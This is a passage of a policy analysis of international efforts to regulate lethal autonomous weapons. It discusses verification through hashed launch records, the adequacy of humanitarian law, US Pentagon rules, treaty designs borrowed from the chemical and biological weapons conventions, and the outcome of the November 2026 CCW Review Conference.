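Inspectors are unlikely to get the source code. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The code alone would also reveal less than one might expect, because a recognition model's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical values that no inspector can read as instructions.

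The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of ICRAC, suggested a way round this in 2013. For each use of force, the state would keep a record of what the operator saw and did. It would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the record, and deposit the hash with a treaty body. The record could stay secret unless a dispute arose. The state would then produce it, and the treaty body would calculate the hash again. Even a small change to the record would almost certainly produce a different hash.

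Gubrud and Altmann wanted records to show that a human had controlled each attack, which suits a ban on autonomous weapons, but such records also suit limits on use. For the vehicle-seeking drone, the record could contain the software version, target class, search area, time limit and name of the responsible officer. A state could also deposit a hash of the reviewed software, so that investigators who recovered a drone with readable memory could check whether it was running that version.

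A hash cannot show that a record was true when it was made. A state could leave some launches out, or use drones with software it never registered. Comparing the number of drones delivered with the numbers launched, lost and still in store would expose some of these omissions, but only if the state let somebody count them. An attack drone also usually destroys its memory on impact and cannot transmit under jamming, so its final seconds of camera footage are often lost. The launch settings survive at the ground station. A treaty should therefore rely mainly on launch records, which also document the moment when people have to make their legal judgements.

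The December draft did not require such logs. Its reference to "traceability" came closest, but the final report dropped it. In den Bosch also shortened the paragraph on national investigations to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". Armies have their own reason to keep logs, because they need to know why a drone hit the wrong truck, but getting them to share the logs is harder.

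States can adopt limits on use before they solve the problem of verifying compliance. The mines protocol has operated for decades without inspectors, but its record shows that compliance then depends heavily on each army's discipline.

### Does existing law already do the job?

After the report's adoption, Russia said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important but wanted states to choose the forms and methods of control themselves. The United States also opposes new binding rules, according to ThePrint. But it leaves somewhat more room for common work, since it asked for further talks on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice.

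There is a reasonable case for this view. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are general rules that have outlasted many changes in technology. New terms such as "predictable" have no settled legal meaning, and a fixed limit written for today's drones may work poorly for later ones. Russia added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

The most persuasive reply is that IHL requires a judgement about each attack but does not specify how long or how large an attack may be. Article 36 (2016), Moyes's campaign group, warned that armies could interpret "attack" more and more broadly until human legal judgement became meaningless. For example, a commander might release 200 truck-seeking drones over a province for a month and treat the whole operation as one attack. The duty to take precautions would make this hard to defend, but no existing rule sets a maximum area or duration, as limits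 on use would.

In den Bosch also mentioned the argument that IHL may leave a gap in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals rather than machines. This is less convincing as an objection to autonomy in general, because a person still launches the weapon and a state is still responsible for it. The gap appears mainly when nobody could have foreseen the particular strike, and better records and limits on use would narrow that gap.

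Austria feared that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Pakistan argued in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets new problems, not whether its wording already appears in IHL. The mines protocol supports Pakistan's argument. States included in it a 30-day deadline for a mine to destroy itself, which no general rule of IHL contains, because the general rules had not been specific enough.

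### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States is a good test of national control because it has published detailed rules. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The directive also requires realistic testing and new tests after a weapon is changed. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or obtain further instructions.

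Much of this resembles what the GGE deleted. Tan (2026) notes the similarity in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (US and Russia reportedly weaken safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons), a Xinhua summary of the Washington Post report. So the United States can hardly have objected because no army could work under such standards. It probably did not want to be obliged to other states to follow them, or expected its own standards to change.

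In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. He also ordered an update to the directive that month, but the government had not published it by late September. Bondar and Mande want a wider definition, while Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee voted that summer to approve rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

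Even if the new directive is strict, the episode weakens the case for relying on national control. A president can order a revision within three months, and other states have no right to object. Private agreements can depend on the same policy. Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the revised directive required human control in fewer cases, the contract could allow the AI to direct weapons independently in more of them without being amended.

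## Which other treaty designs handle technology that cuts across many systems?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the best-developed example, covers every toxic chemical except those held for permitted purposes. A test based on purpose would work poorly for targeting software, partly because the CCW has no inspectors to apply it. Of the other designs, a general protocol on autonomy with technical annexes looks the most practical. Separate protocols for particular uses would be more precise but leave gaps. An agreement on all military AI would cover the most but would probably require little of the states that joined.

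### Chemicals that are only sometimes weapons

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and it also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and textile dyes, and can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Banning such chemicals by name would have closed factories, and a chemist could have evaded the ban by inventing a new poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses a general purpose criterion, which works in three steps.

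An official first asks whether a substance is toxic. The treaty text, reproduced by the University of Oslo, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Precursors, the ingredients of such chemicals, also count.

The official then asks what the chemical is for. The treaty text published by NTI, an American security organization, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against poison; law enforcement; and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. An army may therefore store hydrazine, a very toxic rocket fuel, or fire white phosphorus to make smoke. States also write the test into national law, as Botswana did in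 its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act*, so that it applies to companies and individuals.

Finally, the types and quantities have to match the purpose. A waterworks can justify 20 tonnes of chlorine, but a laboratory that tests gas masks can justify only a few grams of the nerve agent sarin. A chemical that fails this test is a chemical weapon even if it is stored in a barrel and nobody has built a shell for it. The treaty separately covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions.

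The treaty also has three schedules, or lists of chemicals, but these only determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. For example, states must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third schedule. WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student simulations of the treaty body, stresses that a chemical intended as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it is on a schedule. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, found that Syrian forces had used it as a chemical weapon.

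### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already used a similar rule. According to the US government's *CWC Article by Article*, it bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use them in war. The rule does not depend on a list of diseases, so it covers an engineered virus that nobody could have made in 1972.

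The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly under cover of civilian research. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Chemical weapons inspectors have a much better record. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The system behind this is demanding. The OPCW asks states for whatever they still know about transfers of chemical weapons as far back as 1946, and for a destruction schedule with types and approximate quantities, according to its *Declarations* page. States must also pay for destroying their weapons and for the OPCW's checks on that work, according to *Information About the Convention*, from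 India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The two treaties differ in more than inspections. An army needs tonnes of a chemical to fight a war with it but can grow an arsenal from a flask of bacteria, so the quantity a government holds is weaker evidence of its intentions for biological agents. Inspections can also fail, as they did when Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Still, if nobody checks a purpose test, each government judges its own purposes, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under that arrangement.

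### What is targeting software for?

A treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could cover all software that can recognize people or vehicles and steer a machine towards them, except where its owner intended it for a permitted purpose. Rescue robots, farm machinery and self-driving cars would be exempt. The main attraction of this approach is that it would cover a recognition model whether it ran inside a drone or on a server far from the front, without needing a definition of autonomy.

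However, the quantity part of the test would restrict almost nothing, because a recognition model can be copied at no cost and the same model can guide one drone or 100,000. In this respect software is more like bacteria than chlorine, so the Biological Weapons Convention, the weaker of the two treaties, is the closer precedent. Inspectors could count drones and warheads instead, but this would not show which drones find their own targets.

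More fundamentally, a test based on purpose would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to chemicals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may never use poison as a weapon of war, so its test mostly has to separate fighting from peaceful activity. Most governments in the CCW talks want to keep some autonomous weapons, such as missile defences, so their test would have to separate one military purpose from another, within the same army and sometimes within the same program.

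The test therefore fits best with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A drone has to recognize people to avoid them, so a treaty could permit person-recognition software for that purpose only, and require engineers to build it so that recognizing a person can stop an attack but never start one. Inspectors could check this by showing the drone pictures of people and watching how it responds. But the result would hold only until the next software update, just as a sample from a chemical plant reveals little about what the plant makes a month later.

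All this depends on inspectors and declarations, and the CCW requires neither inspections nor declarations of the kind needed. A useful declaration would list the target classes in each model, the weapons that can run it and the purpose of each. Without checks, a purpose test would have the same weakness as the phrase "primarily designed" in the protocol on incendiary weapons.

*Killer Instinct*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, nonetheless argues for basing a treaty on disarmament law. It objects that humanitarian and human rights law focus on human actors and that states have a history of breaking them. That history is a good reason to want inspections, but the same states would have to agree to admit inspectors. Human Rights Watch was more practical in 2020, finding that no single source is a model for autonomous weapons but that existing law offers precedents for each element of a treaty.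 The chemical treaty's most useful element may be its separation of a general rule from lists that states can update.

### A general protocol with annexes

In this design, the main text of a protocol would define autonomous weapons by function and set the basic prohibitions and duties. Annexes would hold the details likely to become outdated, such as time limits for each class of target, test methods and the contents of launch records. Protocol V is a precedent for the main text, since it applies one set of duties to almost every kind of munition. The term "framework protocol", which came up in the CCW in November 2026, would fit such a text.

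The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) proposed an early candidate for the main definition in *The Killer Robots Are Here*. She complained that nobody had defined autonomy coherently for the law of armed conflict, and that people were mixing up legal, ethical and political arguments as a result. Her definition covers a weapon system that can independently select and engage targets, based on conclusions drawn from gathered information and programmed constraints. Because armies already had such weapons, she expected a ban to fail and preferred regulation that would steer their development. Moyes's proposal would supply much of the annexes' content, because it concerns which parameters a user has to understand and manage.

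The chemical treaty shows how the updating could work. Changing one of its articles requires a special conference, where a single "no" vote can block the change. Changing the schedules is easier. If the OPCW's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full membership decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change takes effect 180 days after members are notified.

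States used the easier procedure after the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents missing from the schedules. Using it was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Members agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The CCW has no such shortcut. An amendment to a protocol, including its technical annex, has to go through the same stages as a new protocol and binds only the states that accept it. The figures in the 1996 mines annex have not changed in thirty years. This has done little harm, because mine batteries still run down much as they did then, but a standard test for recognition software could be out of date within months. A sixth protocol would probably need its own amendment procedure.

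Annexes would cover weapons and methods that appear after the negotiations better than a single fixed protocol would. If armies began to split targeting between a satellite and a swarm, members could add a test for the whole network without reopening the definition. The annexes could also be very exact, but the main text would be less so, and lawyers would argue about which annex applied to a missile that can target both ships and trucks.

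A stronger objection for governments may be that a majority could change their obligations after they joined. A treaty could let objecting states opt out of a change, but then two armies fighting side by side might have different time limits. Easy amendment would also let members under military pressure lengthen a 20-minute limit to two hours as quickly as they could shorten it. Negotiators could reduce that risk by reserving the fast procedure for test methods and stricter limits.

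Support for a general protocol is fairly broad, but support for this way of updating it is harder to gauge. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists fourteen sponsors of the 2023 version of "Draft Protocol VI", up from eleven a year earlier. The 2023 sponsors included Colombia, Kazakhstan and Peru, but no major military power.

### One protocol for each use

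States could also write several short protocols, each about one use of autonomy. One might forbid autonomous attacks on people, another might limit vehicle-seeking weapons in towns, and a third might require supervision of air defences. Each could be nearly as precise as the ban on blinding lasers, because its drafters would not need wording that covers both a submarine-hunting weapon and a quadcopter.

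The idea has some support beyond the CCW. Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI in 2025, many wanted rules based on how armies apply the technology rather than on the technology itself. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be an obvious first protocol, although the ICRC wants it in the same instrument as limits on other weapons.

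Splitting the rules might produce a ban on targeting people sooner, since states would not have to settle the status of ships' guns first. It could also cover uses that a single CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would miss. The clearest example is AI in nuclear command, because nuclear weapons are not conventional weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text.

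That vote also shows that a narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement. The United Nations recorded 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were among those against, and the other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Yet Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. The wording may be part of the problem, because command, control and communications cover far more than the decision to launch. A rule about that decision alone would be narrower and, at least in principle, easier for these governments to accept.

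For autonomous weapons, the biggest drawback would be the gaps between protocols. If a state had accepted only the protocol on vehicles and then updated its drones to search for people, that protocol would no longer cover the drones, and no specific rule would apply to them. This is quite likely under the CCW because members choose which protocols to accept, so a state could accept those that suited its army and decline the ban on targeting people. Negotiators could require members to accept that ban together with any other protocol on autonomy, but this would bring back much of the package deal that the design was supposed to avoid.

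### An agreement on all military AI

The widest design would regulate AI throughout the armed forces. The closest existing arrangements are voluntary. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and each of the three so far has ended with a document that states can endorse. More than 50 countries endorsed the document from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

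The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, won less support. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The list kept by Spain's foreign ministry later grew to 45. Neither China nor the United States joined it, making this the first REAIM document without either of them. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

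The 20 principles in the A Coruña text, among other things, affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and ask states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". With that exception, it is hard to see how a state could break the last commitment. RSIS found that the summit also left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use and a permanent forum for dialogue.

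The UN process has broader participation. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The warning is out of proportion to three days of talks, but it suggests that the US government would oppose a treaty.

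The exchanges on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. According to NDTV, India told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", nearly the same principle CCW members agreed for autonomous weapons in 2019. The broader talks are borrowing principles from the CCW talks but have yet to produce their own rules.

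An agreement on military AI would cover many systems that a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would not, most importantly software that recommends targets to people. American forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. But an AI agreement could leave out weapons that a protocol on autonomy would cover, because a weapon can choose its targets without anything engineers would call AI. The table compares the designs, assuming that the general protocol uses the September 2026 definition.

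| Case | General protocol on autonomy | Protocol on attacks on people | Agreement on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches for trucks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Older ship's gun that fires by itself | Probably | No | Doubtful, as it may not count as AI |
| Software that recommends targets | No, if a person must approve each attack | No, for the same reason | Yes |
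| AI that analyses warnings of a nuclear attack | No | No | Yes |
| Police drone that attacks people | Only if drafters extend it beyond war | Only if drafters extend it beyond war | Probably not |

This breadth makes precise rules difficult. A time limit makes sense for a drone but not for software that plans fuel deliveries, so common rules tend to cover only testing, training and responsibility. Governments have also thought less about the wider subject. Only 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI for the 2025 report, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons the year before.

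Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum for military AI and related issues, but they expect the patchwork of existing initiatives and great-power reluctance to make this difficult. UN work on civilian AI is unlikely to provide that forum. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved, by 79 votes to 57, a Russian resolution on governing AI that leaves out military uses.

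The UN discussions on military AI currently leave autonomous weapons largely to the CCW, so some systems can fall under either forum depending on how they are used. If a commander switches off the human approval step in a targeting network, for example, the same software moves from the wider UN talks to the CCW. Even without a treaty on all military AI, states could use the wider talks to agree to keep records of human approvals, so that evidence would already exist if the approval step later became a formality or disappeared.

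## Can a body that works by consensus adopt such a protocol?

It can, and CCW members adopted all five existing protocols by consensus. But Russia and the United States oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and either can block a protocol. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to spend two more years on a text whose legal status they left open. Supporters of a treaty could instead go to the UN General Assembly or write one among themselves. They would probably get stricter rules sooner, but some of the main military powers would stay out.

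Better drafting would not solve this problem, because a government that wants no binding rules can block even a well-written draft.

### What counts as consensus

In the CCW, the chair proposes a decision, and it passes if no member objects. A government can therefore let a decision through without supporting it. It can also accept the decision and put its own interpretation on record, as Türkiye did in September 2026. But one member that persists in objecting can block a decision, and members do not settle the dispute by a vote, even when it is only about an agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement.

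The convention gives a majority slightly more power than this practice suggests. Under Article 8, a majority of members can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference on a new protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and in 1980 states adopted the convention without a vote. A majority could argue that those words only require adoption at a conference, which would allow a vote. But more than forty years of practice support reading them as requiring consensus, and outvoted states would probably refuse to recognize the result.

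A state that opposes a protocol could let the others adopt it and then decline to join, as Israel did with the protocol on incendiary weapons. One likely reason to block it instead is that a protocol also affects states that stay out. Allies and journalists judge those states by it, and if enough states follow it, lawyers may argue that it has become customary law, which binds every state that has not persistently objected.

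### The failures of 2006 and 2011

The 1996 mines protocol placed few limits on anti-vehicle mines, and CCW experts spent the five years after the 2001 Review Conference trying to add more. The United States, Denmark and about thirty other states wanted all such mines to be detectable, and wanted those scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. Russia, China and Pakistan were among those that resisted. An army that wants to stop tanks has reason to prefer mines the enemy can't find, and replacing old stocks is expensive. The Review Conference of November 2006 ended without a protocol on these mines, and about twenty-five states declared that they would follow similar limits as national policy.

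That conference also rejected a proposal to negotiate on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would host talks elsewhere. A year later, CCW members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on these weapons. Russia and the United States accepted the word "negotiate" then, perhaps because the talks outside the CCW had already begun.

By 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol on cluster munitions. It would have banned those made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that had either a very low failure rate or at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruction mechanism. For up to twelve years, states could also have kept using newer munitions that met neither condition. The United States supported the draft and said the protocol would immediately outlaw about a third of the American stock. Russia and China were also willing to work with the draft.

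In 2011, about fifty states, most of them supporters of the 2008 ban, rejected the proposed protocol on cluster munitions. They feared that it would make weapons they had just outlawed look legitimate, and the ICRC also opposed it. The states that wanted strict rules therefore blocked a text that several major military powers could accept. They protected the ban, but Russia and the United States were still not bound by any specific treaty rule on cluster munitions. It is uncertain how much the lack of a protocol harmed civilians, because the protocol's twelve-year delay could have lasted into the mid-2020s.

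Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons are in a weaker position than those fifty states because they have no existing ban to protect. A weak CCW text would be better than nothing for them, at least in the short term, which may help explain why they conceded so much in November 2026.

### From "discuss" to "formulate"

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members asked their chair in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

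The group's instructions became more ambitious over time. In December 2021, members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of existing protocols (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in a mandate that also mentioned the existing protocols (quoted in Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). For five years, then, the experts were instructed to consider the protocols as models, but were never instructed to write a new one.

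Support for the next step grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the 128. Larger figures also circulate because campaigners count different things. According to JURIST, they recorded 98 states during the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, while Løvold cites 130 that have signalled support for a treaty at some point.

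The clearest measure of opinion is a vote on 29 October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members can vote on disarmament. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The opponents of negotiations are isolated, but the 163 states that voted in favour may not all want a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines.

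### Three plans and the outcome

Before the conference, governments had three detailed timetables. Austria and six partners wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. The table compares these plans with the final decision, using the account of the conference documents in a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

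| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six partners | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The outcome combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of meeting days. The experts will have 20 days to finish a text, ten fewer than Schialer planned and five fewer than the Austrian group wanted in a single year.

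In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Amending a CCW protocol is slow, so the point about revision is a good one. The argument about speed is weaker, because under the American timetable the first version would have come a year after Schialer's draft protocol was due. Ratification would have reduced that lead, however. Protocol V, for example, took three years to enter into force.

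### A conference without an agenda

The conference was in trouble before it opened, because the annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines, held on 12 and 13 November, had ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had demanded that observer organizations speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the session stop if any member complained of a breach. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

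Russia raised the same dispute on 16 November, the first day of the Review Conference. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they did much of their work in informal meetings. They also did not formally review the convention and its protocols, which is the main purpose of such a conference.

Even so, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Løvold followed what happened to the wording after that.

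| When | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments, with every option still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
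| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins with almost the same words. A government that can't accept those words in a mandate is unlikely to accept them in a protocol. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

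### What was a "framework protocol"?

The Friday afternoon proposal was for a protocol that would "specify" and "codify" the humanitarian law that already applies, set out measures to help states follow it, and develop further rules "where appropriate". Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was or how it would fit into the CCW, which is itself a framework convention.

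In treaty law, a framework agreement usually sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. A framework protocol could therefore have been a general protocol with technical annexes. Unlike guidelines, it would have bound the states that accepted it.

The term disappeared within hours. Delegates first simplified the design to an ordinary protocol and then gave up the commitment to a protocol altogether, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they rejected the design on its merits. The accounts also do not mention anyone objecting that autonomy is not a category of weapon. The reported arguments in the last hours were about whether states would negotiate and whether the result would bind them. If Russia had been willing to accept binding rules, the members could probably have found a suitable form for them.

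### What the experts now have to do

Under the mandate, the GGE must work out an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". According to 日本時事新聞, citing the version of the final document that UNODA published as adopted, the instrument should specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states can put them into practice. The experts must also examine whether the law needs codifying and developing. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

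The first two sessions will take place from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will brief the members' annual meeting that November, and the group will submit its report in 2028. The UN estimates that ten days of meetings cost $348,700, and the members approved one more full-time post in the convention's small support unit.

The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed in September, including their description of a LAWS. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, that description excludes weapons if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide both the specific target and the timing. This exclusion is narrower than the one in the June draft and closer to what Brazil wanted. A drone that circles for hours before attacking the one truck its operator chose could therefore still be a LAWS.

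The mandate is a step forward from 2023, since the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than just its elements. But the 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", and five years of work under it and the next mandate produced no rules. The new text also needs consensus twice, first among the experts and then among the members in 2028.

Past mandates suggest that the choice of verb matters less than the argument over it implied. In 2002, members told experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war without deciding that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as Protocol V. In 2007, they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but four years later they had still not adopted a protocol. "Elaborate" is more useful to Russia as a political defence, because Russia can say in 2028 that it never agreed to treaty negotiations.

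### Where governments stood

Russia still held that existing law is sufficient, and the United States also opposed negotiating a treaty, though for somewhat different reasons. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiations. According to the outlet, Washington feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it.

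China's position is harder to determine. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started and that can learn and expand their own abilities. Hardly any weapon that an army would want fits this description. China could therefore accept a narrow ban without giving up much, and its abstention in October did not rule this out.

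Britain took a middle position. Reuters reported that Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the outcome would be binding, according to *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), from the news digest Semblen. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes comments to Politico by two EU diplomats, who listed Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. The two reports are compatible, since a government can support negotiations and still prefer a voluntary outcome. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and some of the wording on Friday night closely resembled this idea.

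Austria and its partners began the week with the most ambitious proposal. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that by the final hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

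### The case for staying in the CCW

Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. A treaty that none of them joined would not directly limit most of the armies developing these weapons. Governments with dangerous neighbours worry about this most. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not necessarily binding ones, and that the states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 agrees, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving the weapons around it unregulated. North Korea has never joined the CCW, so a CCW protocol would not bind it either.

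Britain, Japan and South Korea fall between the two camps. They might accept a moderate CCW protocol but would be much less likely to join a treaty written by the keenest supporters of a ban. Losing them may be the greatest drawback of negotiating outside the CCW, because they have modern armies and arms industries and have not ruled out every kind of agreement.

States' positions can change, too. The United States opposed a ban on blinding lasers until shortly before the 1995 protocol, and it supported limits on anti-vehicle mines that Russia resisted. Both countries have already accepted a description of autonomous weapons and a list of basic safeguards, so if a later government in either one wants binding rules, much of the text will be ready. But the experts must report in 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029.

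Even if the text is voluntary, armies could copy its limits into their manuals and purchase contracts, and allies could ask each other to follow it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference that the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

### The case for leaving

The case for staying is strong only if the states with a veto might eventually agree, and Russia gave little sign of that in November. If Russia will not accept binding rules in any forum, moving the talks would not lose its participation, and the choice would be between a treaty without Russia and no treaty. Løvold concluded from the conference that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act elsewhere. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the bans on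 mines and cluster munitions.

Such a process can move quickly. Canada's invitation in October 1996 led to a signed ban on anti-personnel mines fourteen months later, and the cluster munitions talks took about fifteen months from their first meeting to an agreed text. Governments that share an aim can also write stricter rules. They could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which they would not have to persuade Russia to accept first, and they could extend it to police and border guards. But such a treaty, like the two earlier bans, does little to stop the states that want the weapons most.

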